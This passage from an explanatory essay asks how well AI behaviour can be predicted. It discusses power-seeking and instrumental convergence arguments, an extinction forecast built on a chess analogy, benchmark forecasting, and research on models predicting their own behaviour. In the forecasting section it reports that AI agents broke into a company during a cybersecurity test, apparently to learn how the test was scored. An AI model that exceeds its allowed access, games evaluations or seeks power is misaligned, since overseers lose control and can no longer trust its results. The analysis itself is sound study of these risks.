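A weakness of the model is that two complete plans may be equally attractive to a random agent, but most plans could still start with the same step. If 90 out of 100 equally likely plans begin with getting more computing power, the agent will probably get more computing power. The even odds between any two plans don't settle whether real decisions are like this, which is an empirical question. In a reply to critics, Gallow said that the part of his model to object to was its probability distribution over desires. Developers don't choose desires at random, so an AI they train to fetch milk is probably more likely to want to fetch milk than to want most other things.

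Gallow accepts that even a weak bias might be some reason to worry, but he objects when people infer "likely" from "more likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

### When is power worth having?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of results it could bring about, including gambles between them. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent that maximises expected value can't do worse by choosing it. Survival usually fits this description, because a living agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do.

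Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so neither option contains the other. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then always tell us which option an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof uses a choice like the following, here with ten possible outcomes:

- Shield: the agent rules out one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely.
- Boost: the agent raises the chance of one outcome to 25 per cent, and the other nine have a chance of 8⅓ per cent each.

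Suppose the agent is easy to please and values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Shield lets it rule out the bad outcome, for an expected value of 1, while Boost gives it about 0.92. Now suppose the agent is hard to please and values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Shield gives it about 0.11, while Boost gives it 0.25. To predict the choice, we need to know which kind of agent it is, but not which outcomes it likes.

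The difficulty disappears if one option is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option could be better for an agent that maximises expected value, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. An agent with a good chance of getting such power would be tempted to try unless it already expected a very good result or stood to lose a lot by trying. But in a world where many agents hold one another in check, as people do now, Tarsney thinks convergence may be of little help in predicting what any of them will do.

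A forecast that a superintelligence would seek power therefore depends on how close to absolute power the superintelligence could get. Tarsney adds that we don't need high confidence to be concerned, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough.

### Predicting the end without the steps

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the chess argument to human extinction. They claim to know that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but not how, just as an amateur who plays Stockfish knows that he will lose, but not how. Gallow quotes a 2023 statement of the view, in which Yudkowsky calls everyone's death "the obvious thing that would happen" if people build a superhuman AI in anything like current circumstances.

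We know a chess program's goal, but Yudkowsky and Soares say we wouldn't know a superintelligence's goals, because developers train AI systems instead of writing their goals by hand. They argue that this hardly matters, because almost any goal that training might produce would be easier to achieve with the resources people depend on, and very few would be best served by keeping people alive and well. The forecast therefore relies heavily on instrumental convergence.

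If Gallow is right, random desires alone don't make extinction likely. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer with Tarsney's result about absolute power, since they expect a superintelligence to be able to overpower everyone. Their forecast of extinction is then much stronger for a single system that quickly outclasses all others than for many systems that improve gradually and restrain one another.

Critics of the book also object that training is not a random draw, because developers choose the training data, test the results and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that success in training doesn't determine what a system will want afterwards. People evolved a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, then invented sweeteners that provide almost none. The comparison shows that such a divergence is possible, but not how often it would happen when developers can look for it and correct it.

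A superintelligence also has no equivalent of an Elo rating. We can be almost certain of losing to Stockfish because it has played a great many games against strong opponents. Nobody has seen a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence, so the forecast that we would lose rests on the argument alone. It may still be right, but the chess comparison makes it seem better supported than it is.

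### The forecasting record so far

Forecasts about existing AI systems have had mixed results. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found steady growth in its capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, so extending the trend would have worked reasonably well. Forecasts for individual tests have been worse. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reported that the median forecast for one coding test was 14 per cent, but AI systems reached 33 per cent.

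Conduct is even harder to predict. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Someone who knew how capable the agents were and that they were supposed to do well on the test could not easily have deduced this from the trend in the index.

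Forecasters have predicted these systems' overall performance more successfully than their behavior in particular situations, much as Elo ratings can predict who will probably win a chess game but not which moves they will play. However, none of these systems was a superintelligence, and an index that has been steady so far may not remain so.

### Does a system predict itself best?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give an argument that applies even to a highly intelligent predictor. They assume that no intelligent agent can be certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If a fairly simple program could predict whether an AI's decisions would be safe, the AI could run the program on itself and know the result of its own deliberation in advance. They conclude that no such program exists.

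Their example of a decision is whether to have pasta or ratatouille for dinner. A diner may not know which she will order until she has thought about it, but she can be confident before she opens the menu that she won't decide to stab the waiter. A safety check needs only this second kind of prediction. An AI could learn from the check that none of its possible decisions will open the floodgates, but not which decision it will make, so it would still have to choose among them.

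In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour and asked it the same questions. The first model usually predicted itself better than the second model did. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was the more capable model.

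In this experiment, the more intelligent predictor did worse because it had only examples of the other model's behaviour. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model has some access to facts about itself that aren't in its training data. When they changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself partly changed to match. But the method worked only on simple tasks, and failed when a model had to predict features of longer writing, such as a story.

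Later evidence is less favourable to self-knowledge. In 2025 Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked 21 open models which sentences were grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues did not first train the models to predict themselves, which may partly explain why their results differ from earlier findings. Some apparent self-knowledge may also just reflect similarity between models. If so, an engineer could replace the AI's account of itself with predictions from a closely related model that has less reason to mislead her.
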